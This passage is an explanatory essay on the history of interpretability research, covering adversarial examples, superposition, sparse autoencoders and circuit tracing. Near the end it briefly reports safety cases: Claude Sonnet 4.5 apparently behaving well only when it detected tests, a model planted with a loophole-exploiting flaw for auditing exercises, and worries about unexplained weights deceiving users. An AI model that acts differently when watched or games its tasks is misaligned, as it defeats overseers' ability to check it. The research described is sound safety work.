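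For digits, distortions averaging about 0.06 made one network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost impossible for people to read, yet 51 per cent were still classified correctly.

They also tested whether images made to fool one network would fool others. They split the training digits in half and trained three networks, two on one half and one on the other. The table shows the percentage of test images each network got wrong after the images were altered to fool the first. All three got about 2 per cent of the unaltered images wrong.

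| Alteration | Distortion | First network | Different design, same training images | Same design, other training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| The same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest changes rarely fooled the network trained on other images. When enlarged, the changes fooled it far more often than noise of the same size did, so the weakness was not just an accident of one training run.

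These results count against taking the pictures of dog-face and bird-leg units as a sign that networks detect what people see. The network classifies the altered photograph as an ostrich, although people can't see how it differs from the original. It must therefore distinguish ostriches from other classes partly by patterns that people don't notice. It may also use the patterns people notice, since networks classify ordinary and noisy photographs well.

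Szegedy and colleagues could not fully explain how a network could generalise well and still have such errors next to almost every image. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but spread everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could enlarge a small change. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. A bound this high does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would have ruled them out.

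Training a small digit-recognition network on adversarial examples brought its test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with about 1.3 per cent for the best alternative mentioned. The improvement appeared only when the activations of the hidden layers were altered as well as the images.

### Relations between words as directions

Szegedy and colleagues thought that research on words supported their view of units even more strongly. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had published *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* earlier in 2013. Their networks learned a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector, by predicting words from their neighbours in text. Some relations between words turned out to correspond to directions. The standard example is

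king − man + woman ≈ queen

If each word were represented by only two numbers, man could be at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2) and king at (5, 1). The step from man to woman is (0, 1). Adding it to king gives (5, 2), and if queen is at that point, the same direction represents gender for both pairs.

Real vectors do not fit so neatly, and the usual scoring method hides some of the misfit because it picks the word closest to the calculated point after excluding the three words in the question. Suppose queen is actually at (5, 3.5). The calculated point is then 1 away from king and 1.5 away from queen, so the closest word is king. With king excluded, the method picks queen and counts the answer as correct, although the step from man to woman covers less than half of the distance from king to queen. In this example queen is also the closest word to king, so a program that ignored man and woman would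 get the same score. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the king and queen example to motivate the idea that features are directions, but cites a dissenting paper.

Even a perfect score would not show that the individual numbers in a word vector have meaning. Rotating all the vectors together changes those numbers but leaves the distances and relations between the vectors the same. The next layer's weights can be adjusted to undo the rotation, so the outputs stay the same too.

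The same is not true of a layer with rectifiers, because the rectifier acts on each unit separately. For the original pair of pixels, units A and B give 0.9 and 0. Rotating their totals by 45 degrees before the rectifier and back again after it gives 1.4 and −1.4. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning its units are special directions. This encourages features to line up with units during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

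### Matching units to labelled concepts

Whether training does so is a question that Bau and colleagues tested in 2017 with their automatic labelling method, Network Dissection. They replaced the judgement of top images by eye with a score calculated over a whole collection. In most of its images, people had marked which pixels belonged to which concept, such as a lamp, a leg or a kind of fabric. The method works as follows:

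1. Record a unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the values exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

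If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 5,000, and 300 pixels are in both groups, the score is 300 / 5,700, or 0.053. The unit would count as a lamp detector even though 70 per cent of the pixels it marks are not lamps and it misses most of the lamp pixels. The threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks compared.

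They also asked people whether the automatic labels fitted the units' top images, testing only units whose human label raters had already accepted. In the fifth convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because the collection had few labels for simple patterns.

To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated the representation at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network could still classify scenes as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, when it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units.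 Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation.

A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. It compared the best single unit for a concept with the best direction after rotation. Single units matched most concepts better. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a mixture of units looked highly consistent, but the mixture scored lower over the whole collection.

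This is strong evidence against the claim that single units are no better than random directions. It does not prove that they are the best directions, since a search for a direction that matches "lamp" might find one that matches better than any unit. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often lines up with a combination of several units. Their method also misses any feature without a label in the collection. The rotation test covered convolutional units, whereas Szegedy and colleagues were mainly concerned with the last layer before the output.

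Units that match unlabelled concepts also appear in networks that generate images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found units that matched "tree" in a network trained to generate scenes.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units remained difficult to label, especially near the output. For one unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows synthetic images that combine a yellow dog with a bathtub. The search often produced the same hybrid from different starting images, so the starting image probably did not cause the mixture.

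Olah reported in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units in the image network InceptionV1 quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. He listed polysemantic units as an open problem. He also worried that studying single units might never reveal some features, because each feature was only a small part of many units.

Single units were much harder to interpret in language models. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 units in the language model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of them (1.7 per cent) captured more than half of the variation in a unit's activation. Some units may have had a clear meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the rest.

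A polysemantic unit could be one whose axis lies between the directions of two features. If a layer of two units represented "dog" along one diagonal and "car" along the other, both units would respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features. The problem is harder if there are more features than units, because no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

### More features than units

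Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and showed that training can produce it in small networks. One network compressed five features into two numbers and then recovered them with rectifiers. Training penalized errors on the more important features more heavily. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

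Two features stored on one axis illustrate the benefit. Positive numbers represent one feature and negative numbers the other, so one rectifier can extract the positive part and another the negative part. If both features are active with equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is active independently one time in ten, both are active only one time in a hundred. A network that stored only one feature would lose the other one time in ten.

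In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature partly overlaps with its neighbours. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, measuring along the five directions in order gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Rectifiers with a bias of −0.31 remove everything except feature 1. This also reduces feature 1 to 0.69, which a larger weight can bring back up to 1.

The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are active together. Each gets a value of 0.19, which is too low to pass the rectifier, so both are lost. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets a value of 0.62 and passes, although it is absent. Such errors are tolerable only if features rarely occur together, which is why the network stores more features as they become rarer.

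Units in this arrangement are bound to be polysemantic. If one of the five directions points straight up, the horizontal axis responds to all of the other four. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a layer with many units has room for far more directions.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can calculate with features in superposition, and they found preliminary evidence of a link to adversarial examples. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. They had no settled definition of a feature, but preferred to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to, which they admitted was slightly circular.

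They had better reasons for expecting features to be directions. A unit calculates a weighted sum, so its output grows as the input becomes more like the pattern in its weights. If a feature is a direction, any unit in the next layer can detect it in one step with the right weights, whereas a more complicated code might take several layers to read.

### Recovering directions with sparse autoencoders

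If a layer stores thousands of overlapping directions, neither its units nor a random rotation will reveal them. One way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For a representation x, it calculates

z = f(Wx + b) and x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

where f is a function such as the rectifier, z holds the strength of each direction, and x̂ is the copy of x. The list of directions d₁ to dₘ is much longer than the list of units. In the basic version, training minimises

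‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

over many inputs. The first term is the copying error, as in the autoencoder trained on YouTube frames, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once.

In the pentagon, a point at distance 1 along direction 1 can be written as 1 times that direction, with a penalty of λ, or as the sum of 1.62 times each of the two neighbouring directions, with a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the first description, which identifies the feature that was actually present, without anyone having to specify the features beforehand.

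*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of this kind. It split 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Many of them, including features for DNA sequences and legal language, were much easier to interpret than the units. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

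Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the features were largely the same across different models, which suggests that they were not just products of one training run. They also described the number of features as adjustable, with longer lists giving a finer view of the model. This is convenient for users, but makes it harder to say that any particular list contains the features the model really uses.

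### What the autoencoders missed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once made building larger sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared them with a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to find one direction in a layer's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of request, and a classifier that used only a few of the autoencoder's features to do better on new kinds, since it would have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns.

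The test set contained tricks for getting round a model's refusals that did not appear in training, and innocent requests that looked harmful. The linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. The best single feature from the autoencoder did worse. Classifiers with five or more features came close to the probe on familiar data, but lost more accuracy than the probe on the new data.

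The autoencoder also helped reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm, much as Pomerleau's network had learned to follow the grass. They corrected the data before comparing the methods. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

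Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a better classifier. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. The team partly accepted this, and had also lost confidence in its original prediction. It said it had decided to give research on sparse autoencoders less priority because of several disappointing results, including this one.

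In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary ones in every setting they tried, including those with few examples or unreliable labels. The autoencoders could reveal faulty data, but simpler methods did this about as well.

A method of finding directions without labels failed, but this does not count against the idea that features are directions, because the linear probe that succeeded is itself a direction. The probe's direction may mix many concepts that happen to occur with harmful requests, so its success does not show that the model has a single feature for harmful intent.

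At the end of 2025, the DeepMind team gave a further example in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of Anthropic's tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction. The team still considered them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. It recommended collecting labelled examples instead when researchers already know what they are looking for.

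### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions at all. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so they made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, each with the correct number of directions.

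When every feature was equally common, three of the types reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The exception, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Training rewards accurate reproduction, which depends mostly on the common features.

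For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used a test loosely similar to the one guided backpropagation had failed. They trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values, and compared them with fully trained ones on the usual measures, each of which has a best possible score of 1.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
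| How well descriptions of the features fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random versions did nearly as well on every measure, so a good score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But these versions could still learn a lot. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point. In another, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoder could learn when to use each one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore mainly criticize the measures, and propose the partly random versions as a baseline for future autoencoders to beat.

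The method remains in use. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, lists sparse autoencoders for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to single units in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that the units in a language model's MLP layers give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they used these units to trace circuits without training a second network. MLP layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the units privileged directions, like the convolutional units that Bau and colleagues rotated. It therefore makes sense that they do better than the experience with GPT-2 suggested. But a sparse circuit just involves few units, and each of those may still respond to several unrelated things.

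## Why understanding was expected to become possible, and how the expectation has fared

In 2015, before anyone had traced a circuit through a language model, Open Philanthropy asked Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt where machine learning was heading. Its notes from the two conversations, on 21 March and 28 April, list "Transparent/robust AI" under "Likely and/or hoped for progress in the next 5 years or so", along with language translation, self-driving cars and better matching on dating websites.

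The notes give no argument for this item. It is also unclear from them who suggested it, or whether that person thought it likely or only hoped for it, so it hardly counts as a forecast. Transparency here meant that a programmer could understand the reasoning behind a system's predictions, which is less than a full description of the procedure in the weights. There was fairly little work on transparency compared with accuracy. Transparency was also a harder problem in one respect, because researchers can score accuracy one prediction at a time, while transparency is a property of the whole model or of a whole set of predictions.

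In a post about its own research that summer, MIRI remarked that many AI researchers were working on transparency tools for neural networks. It took this as a sign that the field was gradually improving its poor understanding of why such networks worked. The post contains no estimate of when the tools would be good enough.

### Grounds for hope, then and later

One reason for optimism is that researchers have full access to an artificial network. Neuroscientists typically record from hundreds of cells for some tens of minutes, whereas anyone with a copy of AlexNet can read every weight, record every activation and change either. This was already true in 2015, but the notes do not mention it as a reason to expect progress. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei encouraged neuroscientists to enter the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks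 than from biological ones.

Another reason is that few people had tried. Open Philanthropy noted the shortage of work in 2015 but did not infer that progress would be quick. Its notes suggest why researchers stayed away. Steinhardt complained that reviewers expected every paper to beat another algorithm on some measure, and that a doctoral student who wanted a top academic job needed about three papers a year. Olah thought the field rewarded clear explanation too little. If incentives like these were the main obstacle, people who ignored them might find a lot quickly. But Amodei recalls that, for decades, the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand these networks, so some researchers may have stayed away because they expected to fail.

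A third argument, made later in discussions of circuits around 2020, is that training fits a network to a world full of trees, cars and other things that recur in similar forms. A network that recognises them well should reflect some of that structure. This answers the objection that some calculations have no simpler description than the calculation itself. SHA-256, a standard procedure for scrambling data, is an example, because its designers made sure that no shortcut would predict its output. If a trained network were like that, reading every weight would not help anyone understand it.

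This is a reason to expect structure, but not necessarily structure that people recognise. Adversarial examples suggest that image networks use patterns people do not notice. An automatic search can also solve a familiar problem in a strange way. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design ignored the capacitors, which a human designer would have needed, and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI's point was that tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this. Someone who inspected the board for the parts of an ordinary oscillator would also have missed it.

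### Whether separate networks learn the same features

If every training run produced different features, an explanation of one network would be of little use for the next. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) examined whether four networks trained from different random starts learned the same features. All four used AlexNet's design without its division into two halves, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of photographs correctly.

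The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so Li and colleagues first had to find each unit's counterpart. They recorded activations over the whole set of validation images and looked for the unit in the other network with the highest correlation. If a unit gives 0, 0, 2 and 2 for four images, a unit in another network that gives 0, 0, 6 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with it, because correlation does not depend on scale. A unit that gives 0, 2, 0 and 2 has a correlation of 0. A unit that gives 0, 0, 0 and 4 responds to only one of the two images that activate the original unit, but its correlation is still 0.58, so a cut-off of 0.5 allows quite loose resemblances.

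Even so, many units had no match above 0.5. Some of these might correspond to a mixture of units in the other network, so the researchers also trained a mapping that predicted each activation in one network from a weighted sum of activations in the other. A penalty pushed most of the weights towards zero, which limited how many units each prediction used.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 (%) | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty of 0.001 | Prediction error, penalty of 0.1 |
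|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The strongest penalty gave an error near 0.5 in every layer, which seems to be roughly what a useless prediction would score. In the first two layers, the mapping had a much lower error, which rose only slightly under the moderate penalty. With that penalty, it used an average of only 2.5 units to predict each unit in the second layer. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers use a mixture of two codes. Some features are represented by a single unit in every network, while others are represented by a small group of units that each network divides up differently. For example, one network might use six units for human faces and another five, so the sixth would have no match in the other network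 even though both represented the same thing.

In the upper layers, the mapping failed almost completely, even with no penalty. Li and colleagues did not know whether the networks differed there or the mapping had trained badly. The evidence for shared features was weakest in the layers whose features responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) later presented convergence as a reason to expect rapid understanding, which the earlier paper had not done. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the last claim were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few important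 networks and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Olah and colleagues did not think correlations between units could show that different networks learn the same features. A unit that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, although they detect different things. They thought it would be convincing to find the same features connected by the same weights in several networks. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence, mainly that they had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in AlexNet and three other image networks.

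A year later, Olah was more confident in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that networks with different designs and training data formed the same circuits as well as the same features. His example of CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, offers evidence both for and against this. Its early layers resembled those of other image networks, but near the output it had units unlike any his group had seen, such as one that responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon".

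Researchers still disagree about how far networks converge, partly because they measure different things. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* lists geometry, topology and shared neighbours among the ways two representations could be "the same".

### A chip that brain-science methods could not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) report an experiment that bears directly on the argument from access. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then does something simple, such as adding the numbers in two small stores called registers.

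Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which allowed an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and interfere with any of them. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience and checked the results against what engineers know about the chip.

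| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Force one transistor at a time to stay on | 186 transistors were essential to only one of the games | Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition and do not specialise in a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some followed brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
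| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but not the reverse in Pitfall | Each affects the other |
| Summarise all activity in six patterns over time | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | These signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

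The methods found real structure in the chip, but it did not resemble the textbook description of how the chip works. Knowing all the connections was not enough to recover that description either. An algorithm that searched the wiring for patterns sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one type.

Researchers use similar methods on neural networks. Collecting the photographs that activate a unit resembles the comparison with pixel brightness, and removing a unit to see which classes the network then recognises less well resembles the test on single transistors. Removal can mislead, as it did with the transistors that seemed to belong to Donkey Kong, because a part can be necessary for one task and still do a general job that happens to matter more there. If a network gets worse at recognising bedrooms without a certain unit, the unit helps with that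 task but does not necessarily represent beds.

Jonas and Kording gave several reasons for their poor results. They studied only the start-up of each game, and every game uses the same adders. Interfering with single transistors would have revealed more if they could have chosen the instructions, for instance to make the chip do nothing but add. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. They concluded that the current approaches were at fault, not that neuroscientists were incapable of understanding the chip. They also warned against generalising too freely from processors to brains.

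The greatest difficulty in studying a processor is that it does different things depending on the program in its memory. A trained image network is easier in this respect because it applies the same weights to every photograph, so each unit always computes the same function of the image. Researchers can also choose the input, and can show the network only curves if they want to study curves. Polysemantic units partly offset this advantage. Like a shared adder in a processor, such a unit contributes to several unrelated results, and removing it affects all of them.

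Jonas and Kording mentioned neural networks only briefly. They thought there had been progress with image classifiers, but called more complex systems completely opaque. They also described a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to know it well enough to build an artificial replacement that does its job. Neuroengineers were attempting this kind of replacement for parts of the brain. In a neural network, anyone who can explain a unit can attempt it by setting the weights by hand.

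### Reading a curve detector from its weights

"Zoom In" appeared on 10 March 2020, nearly five years after Open Philanthropy's first conversation with Olah. It describes work on InceptionV1, a network his group had studied for years. Critics doubted that such networks contained many meaningful units, and some thought they recognised little more than texture. Olah and colleagues replied with detailed studies of a few examples.

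The most thorough concerned a family of units in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The group gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four rest on what the units respond to:

- Images made to excite the units contain curves.
- The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves in the expected orientation.
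- The units respond to drawn curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
- When someone rotates a photograph that excites one unit, that unit gradually falls silent and its neighbour in the family takes over.

The microprocessor study is a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence, even when there is a lot of it. The remaining three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector gets its main inputs from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, over a 5 by 5 grid of positions. The large positive weights from the earlier curve detectors lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, an earlier detector whose orientation fits that part of the curve excites the later detector, and one with the opposite orientation inhibits it.

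In a simplified version, the unit takes input from five positions along the curve, with a weight of 1 for each fitting detector, −1 for each opposite one, and a bias of −3. A complete curve activates all five fitting detectors and gives 5 − 3 = 2. A fragment that activates two of them gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. A curve that activates the five opposite detectors gives −5 − 3 = −8, which also becomes 0.

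The second argument from the weights is that the units in later layers that take input from the curve detectors detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. The third argument is the replacement test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021). The group set all the weights of a small network by hand, using only the ideas they had worked out from InceptionV1. They then showed drawn curves of many sizes and orientations to both the hand-set units and the trained ones, and the hand-set units behaved approximately like the trained ones.

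This is much stronger evidence than a set of top images, and nobody did anything comparable for the microprocessor using the methods of neuroscience. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and that they could not rule out that the units also respond to something else on rare occasions. A comparison on drawn curves would not reveal such responses.

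Another circuit shows how the network recognises dogs' heads from either side. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other over three layers. Later units then respond to both. Olah's group had expected something cruder, since a unit could also detect heads by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They had expected the connections in general to be messy, but found them surprisingly orderly.

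They also found the main obstacle to extending this work. One unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate unit for cars. This finding led the group to describe superposition, which makes weights hard to read. If two units with five meanings each are connected, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can consider these separately.

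Five years after the conversation, researchers could explain some small parts of an image network in the most demanding sense, but they still could not tell a programmer why the whole network had ranked "Samoyed" above "white wolf" for a particular photograph.

### From 50,000 weights to hundreds of billions

In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone in his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. AlexNet has about 1,200 times as many. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many as the circuit. Olah called this difference in size the main weakness of the approach.

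He had several replies. Recurring patterns can shorten the work a great deal. In the curve family, for example, the weights rotate along with the preferred orientation, so an explanation of one unit covers all of them. Larger models might also be easier to understand in some ways. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for a vast amount of human labour. And researchers might find larger structures, comparable to an animal's tissues and organs, that would let them answer questions about safety without accounting for every weight. In 2021 these were all possibilities, and only the saving from recurring patterns had been shown in an example, which came from the early layers of an image network.

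Others worried more about the weights left unexplained. Researchers might explain 95 per cent of a network while the rest did something important, such as deceiving its users. One test is to rebuild the explained part independently, as Olah's group did with the curve detectors, and measure how much performance is lost. A large loss would show that the explanation had missed something. Even if the loss were small, which would be reassuring about ordinary use, the network might still have a rare and dangerous behaviour that hardly affects average performance.

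Olah also described how partial understanding could be useful if full understanding proved out of reach. Researchers might understand one part of a model, such as the part that handles social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time. This would give developers a chance to start over when a model is faulty, and give everyone a better idea of how common such faults are.

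By 2023, a longtime colleague had told Olah, as a matter of fact, that all interpretability research was worthless. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) replied that people tend to treat the task as either easy or impossible, when it could be extremely hard but still possible. He compared it to working out how the Linux operating system functions from the compiled program, without the source code. He added that biologists had not given up on understanding cells even though cells are complicated.

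Olah had a new result from language models. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Some of them, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Karpathy and colleagues' recurrent network lacked this ability when it kept misspelling "Mary". According to Olah, the curve of a model's training error has a visible bump when these heads form, so a mechanism researchers found by studying small parts of the model also explained something about the model as a whole.

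But he thought the field's usefulness for safety would depend largely on untangling superposition, which is more common in transformers than in image networks. Until then, researchers could not be sure what a weight did, and unknown behaviour could always appear.

### The goal for 2027

Much of the optimism in Amodei's essay is based on sparse autoencoders, the most popular attempt to untangle a network's features. By then he was one of the leaders of Anthropic, which he had founded with Olah and others. The company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make the 30 million at most 3 per cent of the total. This estimate also assumes that the model itself uses the features the autoencoders found, which later tests have made less certain.

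Amodei put more weight on recent work with circuits. In March 2025 Anthropic had published attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features are active while a language model answers a question and how they influence one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates one for Austin. Other circuits showed that the model chooses rhymes in advance when it writes poetry. Tracing a circuit comes close to what transparency meant in the 2015 notes, because it gives the reasoning behind one answer. However, people had to find the circuits by hand, and Amodei wrote that they had found only a small number of the millions he expected a model to contain.

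Anthropic had also tested its tools on a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. One team introduced the flaw, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Jonas and Kording had recommended testing methods this way, on a system where the answer is already known. But the essay does not compare teams with and without the tools, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

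On this evidence, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, like an MRI scan in medicine. Anthropic had an earlier target, wanting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the field was ready. He also had an interest in presenting an optimistic picture, since he was urging researchers, governments and competitors to invest in the work and hoped to sell explanations to industries that need them.

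In 2015 three people hoped for progress within about five years, and in 2025 one of them, Amodei, expected success in five to ten. In between, researchers had moved from studying networks that classify photographs to studying language models thousands of times larger, and had explained several mechanisms that nobody could have described in 2015. But the systems that people most wanted to understand had grown faster than the methods had improved, and Amodei described the situation as a race.

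Some researchers have since lowered their aims. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain whole networks. By the end of 2025, it preferred problems where it could check whether a method helped with a practical task. Olah gave up on his earliest approach, topology, but not on circuits. Others, such as Arora and colleagues, were still tracing circuits in 2026.

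The 2027 target is more modest than a complete explanation. It resembles the least ambitious aim Olah listed in 2021, catching problems with some probability, except that the probability has to be high. It will also be difficult to verify. To show that a method detects most problems, researchers need to know how many there are, and they know this only for flaws they have planted themselves. A flaw that arises during ordinary training may be much harder to find than a planted one.
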